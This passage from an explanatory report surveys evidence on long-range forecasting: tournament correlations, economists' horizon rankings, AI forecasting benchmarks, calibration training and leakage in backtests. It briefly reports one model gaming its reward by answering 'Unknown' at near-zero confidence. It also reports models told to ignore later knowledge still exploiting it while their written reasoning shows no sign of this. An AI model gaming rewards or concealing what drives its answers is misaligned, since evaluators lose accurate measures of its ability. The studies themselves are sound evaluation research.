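The Forecasting Research Institute compared each participant's accuracy on the resolved questions with their estimates of risks by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. The most accurate quarter of participants did not consistently give higher or lower estimates than the least accurate quarter. The institute concludes that short-run accuracy so far provides limited evidence about whose long-run estimates are most credible.

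This result means the record doesn't settle the dispute, but it doesn't show that short-run accuracy is useless at long range. One reason is that noise in a score weakens its correlation with everything else, multiplying it by the square root of the score's reliability (the correlation between two equally good measurements of the same skill). If the tournament's scores were as noisy as those in the 2018 competition, where the reliability was about 0.38, the multiplier would be √0.38, or about 0.62, and a true correlation of 0.3 between skill and risk estimates would appear as about 0.19.

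With 169 participants, an observed correlation must be at least about 0.15 to be statistically significant. A true correlation of 0.3 would reach significance only about two times in three, and one of 0.2 only about one time in three. The tournament would very probably have detected a strong correlation but could easily have missed a modest one. Its scores may have been less noisy than these estimates assume if people answered more of the questions, or noisier because questions about the same technology share causes.

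The participants were probably also too similar in skill for a good test. Height matters in basketball, but it is a poor guide to who is best among professionals because nearly all of them are tall. Similarly, if skill varied half as much among the participants as in a wider population, a correlation of 0.3 in that population would shrink to about 0.16 among them, even with perfect measurement. Adding the much less accurate public would increase the variation, but the minister is choosing among credible advisers, so a difference between them and the public wouldn't help him.

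The risk estimates may be noisy as well. Readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 announcement noticed that members of the public gave extinction estimates about six orders of magnitude lower when asked for odds instead of percentages. An institute employee replied that the wording probably affected the experts and superforecasters less, because the experts had mostly considered the questions before and the superforecasters were used to probabilities. Nobody had tested this, and an effect smaller than the one on the public could still be large.

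Many of the early questions could not have shown which side to trust anyway. *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* notes that participants agreed much more about near-term AI outcomes than about the risks from AI. If one person puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 1% and another at 20%, but both give the same forecast for a benchmark in 2024, the result can't favour either of them.

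The most serious limitation is that the institute correlated short-run accuracy with people's beliefs about 2100, and nobody yet knows which of those beliefs are accurate. Suppose the best possible estimate of some risk is 5%. The good short-run forecasters all say 5%, while half of the poor ones say 1% and the other half say 9%. The average estimate is 5% in both groups, so short-run accuracy has zero correlation with the estimates, even though the good short-run forecasters are the ones to trust.

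A strong correlation would also have been ambiguous. If the most accurate participants had all given low estimates, they might have been right about the century, or they might have had a habit of expecting little change. That habit produces good scores over most short periods and low estimates of catastrophe. For example, the no-change rule scored well in the short run, but it would put the risk of extinction at zero.

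The tournament did find that people who scored best on a different measure of skill, reciprocal scoring, gave lower estimates of catastrophe and extinction from every source. Reciprocal scoring rewards people for predicting what other skilled forecasters will say. This result doesn't settle the dispute either, since someone can predict opinions well and still be wrong about the risks.

Waiting until 2100 would not fully solve the problem, at least for extinction. Anyone alive to resolve the question will resolve it as no, so a forecaster who said 1% will get a better Brier score than one who said 6%, whatever the actual risk was.

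### Economists' short-run and long-run views

Research on economic forecasters gives another reason to be careful with short-run rankings. In *How Do We Learn About the Long Run?*, a Federal Reserve Bank of New York staff report, Crump, Eusepi and colleagues (2025) studied individual forecasts from the Blue Chip Economic Indicators survey. About 50 banks, consultancies and other firms answer the survey each month, and it includes long-run questions twice a year. The data cover 16 American economic variables from 1998 to 2016, with horizons of up to 11 years.

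For each survey, the researchers ranked the forecasters from most to least optimistic at each horizon. The rankings at short and long horizons were only weakly correlated, so the forecaster who is most optimistic about next quarter's growth may not be the most optimistic about long-run growth. But the rankings at different long horizons were very similar, and their correlation moved towards 1 as the horizons lengthened.

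Crump and colleagues explain this with a simple model. Each forecaster divides the current state of the economy into a lasting trend and a temporary deviation from it, and expects the deviation to fade. In its simplest form, the forecast for h years ahead is

trend + φ^h × current deviation

where φ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much of the deviation remains after each year. Suppose it is 0.5. Anna thinks that trend growth is 2% but that the economy is enjoying a temporary boost of 1.5 points. Ben thinks that trend growth is 2.5% and sees no boost.

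| Years ahead | Anna's growth forecast | Ben's growth forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.75% | 2.50% |
| 2 | 2.38% | 2.50% |
| 5 | 2.05% | 2.50% |
| 10 | 2.00% | 2.50% |

Anna forecasts higher growth than Ben for next year and lower growth for every year after that. If growth next year is 2.8%, she gets the better score. But she could have scored better only because she spotted the temporary boost. The ten-year forecast depends almost entirely on the trend, and Ben may be right about that.

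Short-run news slightly influenced the forecasters' long-run views. When forecasters raised their short-run economic growth forecast by one percentage point, they typically raised their long-run forecast by about a tenth of a point, with their other short-run revisions held constant. They evidently thought most short-run surprises were temporary.

The study is about what forecasters believed, not how accurate they were, so the best forecasters of next year's growth may also have been the best at ten years. But this is less safe to assume when a forecaster's short-run views correlate only weakly with the long-run views the minister would rely on.

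Researchers could use these data to test whether the forecasters who were most accurate at one year were also most accurate at seven to eleven years. Individual forecasters can be followed from survey to survey between October 1998 and March 2006, and even the longest forecasts from those years had reached their target dates by 2017. The test couldn't show calibration, because the forecasts are single numbers without probabilities. The forecasters also all faced the same few years of American history, including the financial crisis of 2008, so a lucky guess about that one event could decide the long-run ranking.

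### What the 2030 questions could show

The next large group of questions from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament resolves in 2030. The organisers will then be able to compare the same people's accuracy at two or three years and at about eight. This would test directly whether short-run rankings last, which the correlations with beliefs about 2100 could not do. The 25-year forecasts of nuclear weapons and borders allow a similar comparison, but with far fewer people and only two topics.

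Several of the 2030 questions are about AI and its economic effects, including the date of the first publicly known advanced AI, American spending on computer research, labor force participation in rich countries, and the share of American output that comes from software and information services. Others cover global temperature, the cost of green hydrogen, carbon capture, and the share of electricity from solar and wind. Participants also forecast the use of nuclear weapons and the number of international health emergencies with at least 10,000 deaths, which both groups expected to be about two.

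The groups differ clearly on one question, whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by 2030 that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. If he doesn't, a forecaster who said 1% will have a Brier score 0.008 better than one who said 9%, but if he does, it will be 0.15 worse, a gap 19 times as large. His judgement on this one question could therefore strongly affect which group looks better at forecasting AI.

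The organisers will need to be careful with quantities that appear in both sets of questions. Someone who was too optimistic about hydrogen costs in 2024 will probably have been too optimistic about them in 2030, because the second forecast builds on the first. Accuracy at the two horizons would then be correlated even if skill on one topic did not predict skill on another. A better test is whether people who did well on the early climate questions do well on the later AI questions, and vice versa.

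If short-run accuracy predicts accuracy at eight years, the minister will have some reason to prefer advisers with good short-run records, though the evidence will be about people rather than AI systems. The tournament's questions for 2050 cover a longer period than his 20-year forecast, but they will resolve four years after it does.

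## AI forecasters on questions that resolve within months

Most of the evidence about AI forecasters comes from benchmarks whose questions resolve within weeks or months. These benchmarks show how good AI systems have become at forecasting over such periods, but they can't show whether a 10% forecast for 2046 is right. Some recent studies also test whether calibration transfers from one subject to another, which might help indicate whether it transfers from short horizons to long ones.

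### How a live benchmark works

A language model may have read the answers to an ordinary benchmark during training. Live benchmarks avoid this by recording forecasts before the outcomes exist. ForecastBench, a live benchmark that Karger and colleagues started in 2024, automatically collects new questions every night from nine sources. Four are prediction markets and forecasting sites, including Polymarket and Metaculus. The other five supply data on subjects such as share prices, economic statistics and armed conflict, which software turns into questions by filling in templates. One such question is whether the number of protests in Niger will rise by at least 10% by a certain date.

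Every two weeks the software draws 1,000 questions, and developers have 24 hours to submit their systems' forecasts. Skipping hard questions gains them little, because a missing answer to a data question is scored as a forecast of 50%. The software then scores the forecasts each night as outcomes become known.

Forecasters answer each market question once and each data question at eight horizons: 7, 30, 90 and 180 days, and 1, 3, 5 and 10 years. The eight versions differ only in their dates, so differences in topic can't explain why a system does better at one horizon than another.

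The base rate can still change with the horizon. Suppose a share price grows by about 5% a year, with typical yearly swings of 20%. The chance that it will be higher than today is about 51% after a week, 60% after a year and 79% after ten years. A forecaster who knew only these base rates would have an expected Brier score of 0.25 at a week and 0.17 at ten years. As on PredictionBook, a better long-range score doesn't necessarily mean the forecaster knows more.

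Forecasts from 2024 have come due at the first five horizons, up to one year. The first three-year forecasts come due in 2027, the first five-year ones in 2029 and the first ten-year ones in 2034. The best current systems are newer than the benchmark, so their records are much shorter. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (Murphy, 2026) compared several systems in April 2026 on questions from the previous October and November. By then, only the 7-, 30- and 90-day forecasts had resolved. The 200 data questions gave 591 outcomes, but these outcomes are not all independent, since a share price that has jumped after 30 days will often still be high after 90.

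The leaderboards rely on even shorter horizons. New systems appear on a preliminary leaderboard about ten days after they submit forecasts, when only the seven-day data questions have resolved. They reach the main leaderboard after 50 days, when the 30-day questions have resolved too.

### AI systems against the best human forecasters

When ForecastBench began, superforecasters clearly beat the best language model, which did about as well as the median forecast from members of the public. By July 2026 the gap had almost closed. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters' median. Superforecasters still ranked first overall, according to *AI reaches human superforecaster range*, a post by Lightning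 Rod, a company that builds forecasting models. But Cassi's system had overtaken them on market questions, and 17 systems ranked above them on the preliminary leaderboard.

Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes the claim of parity. Its *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* (2026) argues that data questions favour AI because they draw on long, well-organised records. In April, superforecasters led the best AI system on market questions by 80.3 to 75.8, on a scale where perfect forecasts score 100 and answering 50% to every question scores 50. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* adds that the superforecasters' scores come from a single round in 2024. The benchmark's organisers adjust for question difficulty but accept that this adjustment becomes less reliable over time. They planned a new human round for autumn 2026.

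A contest on Metaculus avoids the second problem because people and AI systems compete in the same season. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI systems by 0.26 points per question, a difference far from statistically significant. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual AI system. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had won by 20 points. In the separate Metaculus Cup, which had hundreds of entrants, AI systems came first, second and fifth in September 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*.

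The best AI systems are now about as accurate as the best human forecasters on questions that resolve within months. Some of that accuracy comes from information the minister won't have. On ForecastBench's market questions, systems can see the current market price. Dominus (2026) calculated in *The Copier Line* that 442 of the 527 forecasters tested scored worse than the price they were given, and that none reliably beat it. There is no market price for salt in the wells in 2046. A system that forecasts well by making small adjustments to a crowd's estimate might do much worse without that estimate.

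Murphy used a similar benchmark, a rule that gives the market price on market questions and the base rate on data questions. Of the four AI systems he compared, only his own significantly beat this rule overall, scoring 73.3 to the rule's 69.9 on the same 100-point scale. About two-thirds of the gain came from data questions, and the gain on market questions was not statistically significant.

The minister's question is also conditional, because it asks what will happen if farms pump more. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, written after conversations with Forecasting Research Institute staff in 2026, reports that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions in the institute's tests about a year earlier. The staff thought current systems were still worse at these than top superforecasters. The article also lists long-term forecasting as an open problem.

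Even if an AI system matched superforecasters on 30-day questions, its long-range calibration would remain unverified, because nobody has shown that superforecasters' own 20-year forecasts are calibrated.

### Calibration by subject

A system may be well calibrated on some subjects and badly on others. Karkar and Chopra (2026), in *Future Is Unevenly Distributed*, tested four language models on 150 questions from prediction markets, 25 in each of six subjects. The questions covered January to July 2025, after the models' training data ended. The researchers measured calibration error by sorting forecasts into bins and averaging the gap between the stated confidence and the observed frequency. (Unlike the miscalibration term in the Brier score, this measure doesn't square the gaps.) These are the results for GPT-5, an OpenAI model released in 2025, with and without up to ten news extracts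 per question:

| Subject | Calibration error without news | Calibration error with news |
|---|---|---|
| Geopolitics | 0.09 | 0.16 |
| Politics | 0.17 | 0.12 |
| Finance | 0.20 | 0.14 |
| Entertainment | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| Technology | 0.23 | 0.30 |
| Sports | 0.26 | 0.25 |

Twenty-five questions are too few to establish that GPT-5 was well calibrated on geopolitics and badly calibrated on sports. If a perfectly calibrated forecaster's 25 forecasts fell evenly into five bins, luck alone would produce an average calibration error of about 0.17. Most of the figures in the table aren't far from that.

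Some of the larger errors may come from how the models reported their confidence. GPT-4.1, an earlier OpenAI model, answered 88% of the geopolitics questions correctly, but its Brier score there was 0.40, much worse than the 0.25 for always forecasting 50%. The researchers asked for a yes or no and a confidence between 0 and 1, without saying whether the confidence referred to the answer given or to "yes". In their printed examples, one "no" has a confidence of 0.34 and another has 0.85. If the scoring used the wrong interpretation for some models, a confident and correct "no" from them would have counted as a large error.

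News can mislead a model. Asked whether American tariffs on China would exceed 150% by the end of June, one model first answered no with a confidence of 0.85. After reading headlines that such an increase was likely, it answered yes with a confidence of 0.65, and it was wrong. A long-range forecast about water policy could fail in the same way if a model assumed that farmers would obey an announced limit on pumping.

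### Calibration by horizon

Evidence on how AI calibration changes with the forecast horizon is even scarcer. *LEAP* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of turning the same evidence into a forecast. Usually, a language model reads everything at once and gives an answer. In the paper's alternative, the model starts with a base rate and judges each piece of evidence separately, and a fixed formula based on Bayes' rule combines the judgments. The paper measures overconfidence as a model's confidence in its preferred answer minus its accuracy.

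Overall, overconfidence was about 32 percentage points with the usual method and 15 with the alternative. The difference between the methods grew with the horizon, from 13.3 points for questions resolving after 7 days to 23.3 points after 60 days. These differences don't give either method's calibration at each horizon. But unless the alternative became less overconfident as the questions got harder, the usual method became at least ten points more overconfident between one week and two months.

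This is evidence against assuming that calibration transfers to longer horizons on its own. The researchers' remedy also depends heavily on a sensible base rate. When they removed the base rate, the remedy's calibration error rose from 0.09 to 0.21, worse than the usual method's 0.18. The minister has no such base rate for a new kind of aquifer policy.

Murphy relabelled his system's forecasts to improve their calibration, as in the ten-district example, but found no clear overall gain for his best model. Its forecasts up to 90 days ahead may already have been well calibrated, partly because they were anchored to the market price. Or 791 outcomes may have been too few to detect a small improvement.

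### Training on resolved outcomes

Developers can also train a model to give better probabilities. In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) describe a way to do this with news archives. They pick a past date and write a yes-or-no question about something that was settled later. The model reads only articles from before that date, reasons about the question and gives a probability. A second model, which can read later articles, determines what happened. The first model then receives a reward of log(p) if the event happened and log(1 − p) if it didn't, where p is its forecast. This reward is the log score, another proper scoring rule.

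The model makes four attempts at each question, and training strengthens the reasoning behind attempts that earn more than the average of the four. Suppose the attempts produce these forecasts:

| Forecast | Reward if the event happens | Difference from average | Reward if it doesn't | Difference from average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | −0.92 | −0.44 | −0.51 | +0.72 |
| 60% | −0.51 | −0.04 | −0.92 | +0.32 |
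| 70% | −0.36 | +0.12 | −1.20 | +0.03 |
| 90% | −0.11 | +0.37 | −2.30 | −1.07 |

If the event happens, training strengthens the reasoning behind the 90% forecast most, even if 90% was too high. The mistake shows up only over many questions. If events like this happen 70% of the time, the 70% forecast earns 0.09 more than the average and the 90% forecast earns 0.06 less.

Turtel and colleagues, who work for Lightning Rod, trained Qwen3-32B, an openly available model, on 5,120 such questions. They then tested it on later questions, some written by the same software and some by people on Metaculus:

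| Test questions | Brier score before | Brier score after | Calibration error before | Calibration error after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 written by software | 0.243 | 0.198 | 0.173 | 0.060 |
| 293 from Metaculus | 0.247 | 0.179 | 0.218 | 0.104 |

Before training, the model did barely better than always answering 50%. After training, it was more accurate and better calibrated than a model from the same family with seven times as many parameters. Taking the median of seven forecasts from the untrained model didn't improve its calibration, so the gain came from the training rather than from averaging out noise.

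Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, trained a smaller model, OpenForecaster, on about 52,000 questions that require a name or a place instead of yes or no. One asks who will be confirmed as Ukraine's prime minister by a certain date. The model gives an answer and a probability q that the answer is correct. It scores 1 − (1 − q)² for a correct answer and −q² for a wrong one. If its answer has a true chance p of being right, its expected score is

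2pq − q²

which is highest when q equals p, so this rule also rewards honest probabilities.

When the researchers used only this score as the reward, the model answered "Unknown" with almost no confidence on about 40% of questions. A correct answer at 10% confidence scores only 0.19, so trying a difficult question added little to the reward. They fixed this by adding one point for every correct answer. The extra point doesn't depend on the model's stated confidence, so the model still scores best by stating its true probability. Training improved both accuracy and calibration on 302 later questions from news sources that were not in the training data.

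Both methods can reward a forecast only after its outcome is known. The questions in *Future-as-Label* resolved within days or several weeks. Chandak and colleagues also asked their model about events up to 2028, but they could check only whether its answers were consistent with one another.

Waiting longer before training wouldn't help much. This kind of training can only use events that happen after the model's original training data ends, because the model may already know earlier outcomes, and before the day of the training, because later outcomes can't be scored yet. If a model's data ends in January 2026 and its developers train it to forecast in January 2027, the longest usable horizon is one year. Developers would have to keep using a 2026 model until 2046 to train it on its own 20-year forecasts.

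Training on short-horizon questions could make long-range forecasts worse. Most things that newspapers speculate about don't happen within the next month, so a model can earn good rewards by learning to give them low probabilities. But a dramatic event that is unlikely this month may be quite likely within 20 years. A model that gave it a low probability over both periods would underestimate the long-range risk, and the error would not show up in its scores on one-month questions.

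### Transfer to new subjects

If training on short-horizon questions taught a model something general about judging its own uncertainty, its calibration should also improve on unrelated subjects. Chandak and colleagues tested this on three existing question sets that don't involve forecasting: SimpleQA (obscure facts), GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) and MMLU-Pro (many academic subjects). OpenForecaster was better calibrated on all three than the model it was trained from.

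The model became better calibrated on both MMLU-Pro and SimpleQA, which is good evidence that it learned more than the patterns in news stories. Small models get far more MMLU-Pro questions right than SimpleQA questions, so learning one average level of confidence could hardly have improved calibration on both.

In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026) measured separately how well calibration and discrimination transfer. They collected 96,000 hypotheses that published experiments had already tested, for example that a certain drug makes a certain gene more active in a cancer cell. The hypotheses covered the effects of drugs on cells, genes that cancer cells need to survive, and genetic variants linked to human traits. For each hypothesis, a model read up to 16 results from related experiments and gave the probability that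 the hypothesis was supported.

Without special training, two leading models, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, distinguished supported hypotheses from unsupported ones fairly well, scoring about 75% and 74% on the pairwise measure of discrimination used earlier. But their probabilities were so badly calibrated that their Brier scores were no better than if they had assigned 50% to every hypothesis. A smaller model trained with a proper scoring rule scored 82% on the pairwise measure and had a Brier score of 0.177.

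The researchers then trained a model on two areas and tested it on the third. It was still roughly calibrated, but its discrimination did not carry over because it had learned too little about the new area to tell which hypotheses were more likely to be true. Depending on the area, it kept between 26% and 70% of the performance of a model trained on all three.

Igoe and colleagues acknowledge that the calibration result may have a simple explanation. They balanced the data so that exactly half of the hypotheses in every area were supported, so a model that learned to keep its average forecast near 50% would start with an advantage in any new area. A model that gave every hypothesis 50% would be perfectly calibrated in all three areas without distinguishing supported hypotheses from unsupported ones. If only 10% of hypotheses in a fourth area were supported, that model's forecasts would be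 40 percentage points too high.

The untrained models' errors fit this explanation. The models tended to give probabilities below 50%, and telling them to start from 50% made them somewhat better calibrated. Before balancing, the data did not contain equal numbers of supported and unsupported hypotheses, so some of the errors may have been beliefs that were reasonable about biology but wrong for the balanced test.

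Good overall scores also hid errors in how the models responded to new evidence. The version with the best Brier score changed its forecasts more than twice as much as the evidence justified. This would matter to a minister who planned to ask for an updated 20-year forecast after each year's salt measurements.

### From new subjects to longer horizons

The transfer of calibration between subjects gives some reason for optimism about long horizons. A model that can lower its confidence when it has little information about chemistry might also do so for questions about 2046, and move its forecasts towards base rates. OpenForecaster's results suggest that training can improve this ability in general.

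But moving to a longer horizon changes things that can stay the same across subjects, such as the base rate. It was 50% in all three biological areas, but for the border changes that Tetlock and colleagues studied, it rose from 10% at 5 years to 23% at 25 years. A model's forecasts have to account for how fast such events accumulate, which the model can't learn from questions that all resolve within a month.

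Risks also change over time, as they did for the saltwater forecaster. The same method could be calibrated one year ahead for forests, pension funds and sea walls but fail at 20 years on all of them, because it would miss slow changes that had not yet affected the measurements. Adding more subjects to a one-year test would only make this forecaster look more reliable.

A direct test would be to train a system on outcomes up to 90 days ahead and check the calibration of its one-year forecasts. None of the training studies above did this. ForecastBench suits this test because it has the same data questions at each horizon. Researchers could start more simply by using old systems' 90-day results to relabel their one-year forecasts. They would need to be careful about shared causes, since all the one-year forecasts resolved so far came due in 2025 and 2026, and one economic shock could affect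 hundreds of them. From 2027, they could extend the test to three years.

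## Testing AI forecasters on the past

ForecastBench will have no ten-year AI forecasts to score until 2034. Testing on the past could avoid the wait. If an AI system knew nothing about events after 1990, an evaluator could ask it today for 30-year forecasts from 1990 and score them immediately, because the outcomes up to 2020 are on record. The evaluator could also ask for one-year and five-year forecasts from 1990, and check whether the system was as well calibrated at 30 years as at one.

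In a backtest, a forecaster predicts past events from information that was available before they happened. Weather centres do this when they rerun their models from past dates, but a language model was probably trained on text about what happened next. Leakage occurs when a forecaster gets information about the outcome that it is not supposed to have, and a backtest is reliable only to the extent that it prevents this.

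### How answers leak in

The most obvious source of leakage is the training data. Developers usually state a cutoff date for a model's knowledge, but Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) warn in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* that these dates are a guide for users and not a guarantee, so testing only on later events may not prevent leakage. One version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, with a stated cutoff of October 2023, reported no known meeting between Presidents Biden and Xi that year. When the researchers told it that its cutoff was November 2023, it gave the correct date of their meeting, 15 November. (The answer may have been a guess, because newspapers were already discussing a November visit in October.) Using only events after the model's release is safest, but it limits the test to horizons of months rather than decades.

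Search results can also leak information from after the cutoff date. Many forecasting systems search the web, and an evaluator can restrict them to pages from before a certain date. But publishers update old pages without changing the date. Search engines also rank old pages using newer data, so the selection can hint at what happened later even if every page is correctly dated. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" and limited the search to pages from before December 2018, the results prominently featured the Wuhan Institute of Virology, which became internationally famous only during the COVID-19 pandemic.

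The choice of questions can also reveal their answers. Suppose an evaluator in 2025 asks a model to predict, as of 2021, whether Queen Elizabeth would live to 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so the evaluator can already know the answer only if it is no. A model that knows the test is taking place in 2025 can infer this without forecasting. Paleka and colleagues found this kind of flaw in at least 3.8% of the questions in one published dataset and at least 10% in another. They recommend using only questions for which the evaluator could already verify every possible answer. A 1990 backtest run today could therefore include a question with a 2020 deadline but not one with a 2040 deadline.

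Writing the questions afterwards causes a different problem, because the questions themselves can hint at the answers. Some researchers generate them from news reports, which mostly cover things that happened. One dataset asks whether someone will find a body in a trash can on a particular block of a particular Detroit street in early November 2024. Nobody would have asked this beforehand. Paleka and colleagues found that even weak classifiers could answer more than 80% of that dataset's yes-or-no questions correctly from such patterns.

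### Telling a model to forget

The cheapest way to run a backtest would be to tell a model to ignore everything it knows after a certain date. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, tested whether this works. They gave nine models 477 resolved questions from Metaculus tournaments. Of these, 201 had resolved before the earliest of the models' cutoffs, so every model had probably seen the answers. The other 276 had resolved after the latest cutoff, so no model had. The researchers then told the models to use only knowledge from before January 2023. Their overview gives these Brier scores:

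| Condition | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Model has probably seen the answer, no instruction | 0.11 |
| Model has probably seen the answer, told to ignore it | 0.13 |
| Model cannot have seen the answer | 0.26 |

By these figures, the instruction removed 13% of the advantage that came with the older questions. The main text gives 48%, which fits the paper's other results better. Either way, at least half of the advantage remained. With the instruction, the remaining gap averaged 0.086 for models trained to reason at length and 0.064 for the others. The instruction worked best on business questions, where it removed 91% of the gap, and worst on politics and geopolitics, where it removed 33%, perhaps because the training data covers elections and wars heavily.

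Li and colleagues also asked the models to reason step by step, and checked the reasoning for references to events after the pretended date. About 98% or 99% of it had no such references, but the gap remained. The models trained to reason at length had slightly fewer of these references than the others but a larger gap (0.097 against 0.067). An evaluator therefore can't rule out leakage by reading a model's reasoning.

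One of the paper's examples shows how hard it is to tell from a single answer whether a model already knew the outcome. Asked whether Russia and Ukraine would have a lasting ceasefire by January 2024, a model answered 4%, arguing that ceasefires within a year are rare. The model may have known the answer and invented the argument, but a good forecaster without that knowledge could have written the same thing. In a clearer case, a model asked whether any country would join NATO in 2023 answered 100% and cited ratifications that it should not have known about.

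The size of the gap is less certain than the failure of the instruction. To check whether the newer questions were simply harder, Li and colleagues looked at early forecasts by Metaculus users, who scored 0.232 on the older questions and 0.243 on the newer ones. That rules out a large difference in difficulty for people. But even a model that obeyed the instruction perfectly would have been forecasting at most 15 months ahead on the older questions and at least two years ahead on the newer ones.

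Models also have more background knowledge about the period just before their cutoff than about the world a year after it. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, scored five leading models only on questions that had resolved at least 30 days after their cutoffs, so none of them could have memorised an answer. Four of the five still did significantly better on the earlier questions, by up to 0.061, which is nearly as large as the gap Li and colleagues found for ordinary models. Such background knowledge is legitimate when a model forecasts from its real cutoff. But when a model is tested as if it were 1990, background knowledge of the following 30 years is almost as bad for the test as memorised answers.

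### How much a small leak matters

Zhang and Stadie also worked out how leakage affects a score. Suppose the leak moves the forecast a fraction w of the way from what the model would honestly have said to the actual outcome. The remaining error is (1 − w) times the original, so the squared error falls by

honest squared error × w(2 − w)

If a model forecasts 30% without leaked information and the event happens, its squared error is 0.49. A leak that moves the forecast halfway to the truth, to 65%, cuts the squared error by three-quarters, to about 0.12.

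They tested this by training two copies of a model on the same news-style documents about 988 questions, but removing the outcomes from one copy's documents. Including the outcomes improved the Brier score by about 0.01 with one document per question and by 0.063 with 64. With 64 documents, the improvement was about 13 times as large on the hardest fifth of the questions as on the easiest. Leakage helps most where the outcome was surprising and the training text covered it well, which is true of many of the events that a 30-year forecaster would be expected to miss.

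Leakage distorts measured calibration as well as the Brier score. Suppose a system gives 10% to each of 100 events and ten happen, so it is perfectly calibrated. A leak that moves every forecast halfway to the truth would raise the forecasts for those ten events to 55% and lower the other 90 to 5%. The evaluator would see that every event given 55% happened and none given 5% did, and would wrongly conclude that the system discriminates perfectly but is underconfident.

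Zhang and Stadie prove that it's impossible to tell from a backtest's scores alone how much leakage has inflated them, no matter how many questions the test includes. An evaluator needs something from outside the test, such as a similar model that wasn't trained on the answers. In such comparisons of recent models, they found a clear sign of leakage only in GPT-5.5, whose advantage dropped by 0.078 at its December 2025 cutoff. A clean comparison for a 30-year backtest would require a model trained on nothing from those 30 years.

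### Freezing what a model can look up

Leakage through search is easier to prevent, because the evaluator can control what a system finds. In *HINDCAST* (2026), Ye, Dineen and colleagues replaced the web with a frozen archive of about 18 million Reddit posts and comments from January 2024 to January 2026. For each question, their software returned only documents written before a chosen past date. They used nine openly available models older than the questions, so the models could not have learned the answers in training.

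The questions came from 216 resolved markets on Polymarket. Each model forecast once from memory and once after searching the archive. Searching improved the Brier scores of eight of the nine models. The best score with search was 0.179, from a model that had scored 0.234 without it. The ninth model's score worsened from 0.256 to 0.318, which Ye and colleagues attribute to long chains of reasoning that crowded out the evidence.

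Search helped most with sports and awards, which Reddit users discuss in concrete detail. It did the most damage in entertainment, where nearly all the questions were about whether a certain song would be number one that week. Most songs never get there, and without search the models usually predicted that the song wouldn't. With search, they treated fans' excitement as evidence that it would. On markets that had been open for a long time, search made 144 correct answers wrong and corrected only 106 wrong ones, perhaps because more speculation had built up. If so, a system that searches for opinions about a 20-year water policy could have the same problem.

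The forecast horizons in Hindcast are short. Ye and colleagues normally set the forecast date to the day before a market closed, but most of the markets closed after the archive ended, so the median gap between forecast date and close was 23 days. The archive covers just over two years, so it can't provide both the evidence for a forecast and its outcome if the horizon is longer than that. A frozen archive from 1990 would allow longer horizons, but the training data of any current model would already cover the next 30 years.

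Hindcast is also unsuitable for measuring calibration because of how its questions were selected. An automated judge that knew each outcome searched the archive for evidence, and the researchers kept only markets where it found strong evidence. They then chose roughly equal numbers of yes and no outcomes, although 83% of the original markets had resolved as no. A forecaster who gave every market a 17% chance of resolving as yes, the original base rate, would be perfectly calibrated on the original markets but 32 percentage points too low on the selected ones.

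### Models that have never read about the future

A time-locked model avoids leakage through training because its developers train it only on text written before a chosen date. Researchers have built several:

| Model | Training text ends | Longest horizon that had resolved by the end of 2025 | What its developers tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChronoGPT | Each year from 1999 to 2024 | 26 years | Next-day share returns |
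| DatedGPT | Each year from 2013 to 2024 | 12 years | Next-day share returns |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 112 years | Surprise at later events |
| talkie | 1930 | 95 years | Surprise at later events |

He, Lv and colleagues (2025), in *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models*, checked ChronoGPT for leaks of later text by asking each version to complete a list of American presidents. No version correctly named a president who took office after its cutoff. This is reassuring, but the result partly reflects how weak the models are. Every version from 2015 onwards wrongly gave George W. Bush as the winner of the 2008 election. A model that makes such mistakes about the past could fail to name a future president even if some later text had leaked in.

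In *DATEDGPT*, Yan, Tang and colleagues (2026) had their models rate 61,290 news headlines as good, bad or neutral for a company's share price. With a model trained only on earlier years, a typical increase in the rating was associated with a next-day return 0.28 percentage points higher. With the 2024 model, which had read text from the whole period, the return was 0.33 points higher. Leakage therefore seems to have inflated the apparent skill by about a sixth at this very short horizon, although the 2024 model may also have been slightly better in general.

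For 30-year forecasts, the models trained on older text are more useful. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes TypewriterLM, which was trained on British and American text from 1700 to 1913, mostly books from Harvard's libraries. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a model trained on about five times as much text, including newspapers, patents and court cases, up to the end of 1930.

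### What surprise measures

Both teams tested how surprising their models found later events. A language model gives a probability to any piece of text, building it up word by word. The less probable the text, the greater the surprise, which the researchers measure in bits per byte:

surprise = −log₂(probability of the text) ÷ length of the text in bytes

A text with a probability of 1 in 1,024 carries ten bits of surprise, since 1,024 is 2 to the 10th power. Dividing the bits by the text's length makes short and long descriptions comparable.

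Levine and colleagues measured talkie's surprisal (how improbable the model rates a text) on nearly 5,000 short descriptions of events from the *New York Times* and averaged it by decade. Surprisal rose after the 1930 cutoff, especially for events of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. Luo and colleagues found a similar rise around the cutoffs of three historical models, using 2,344 events from Wikipedia's timelines. A modern model showed no such rise, so descriptions of later events are not simply harder to predict.

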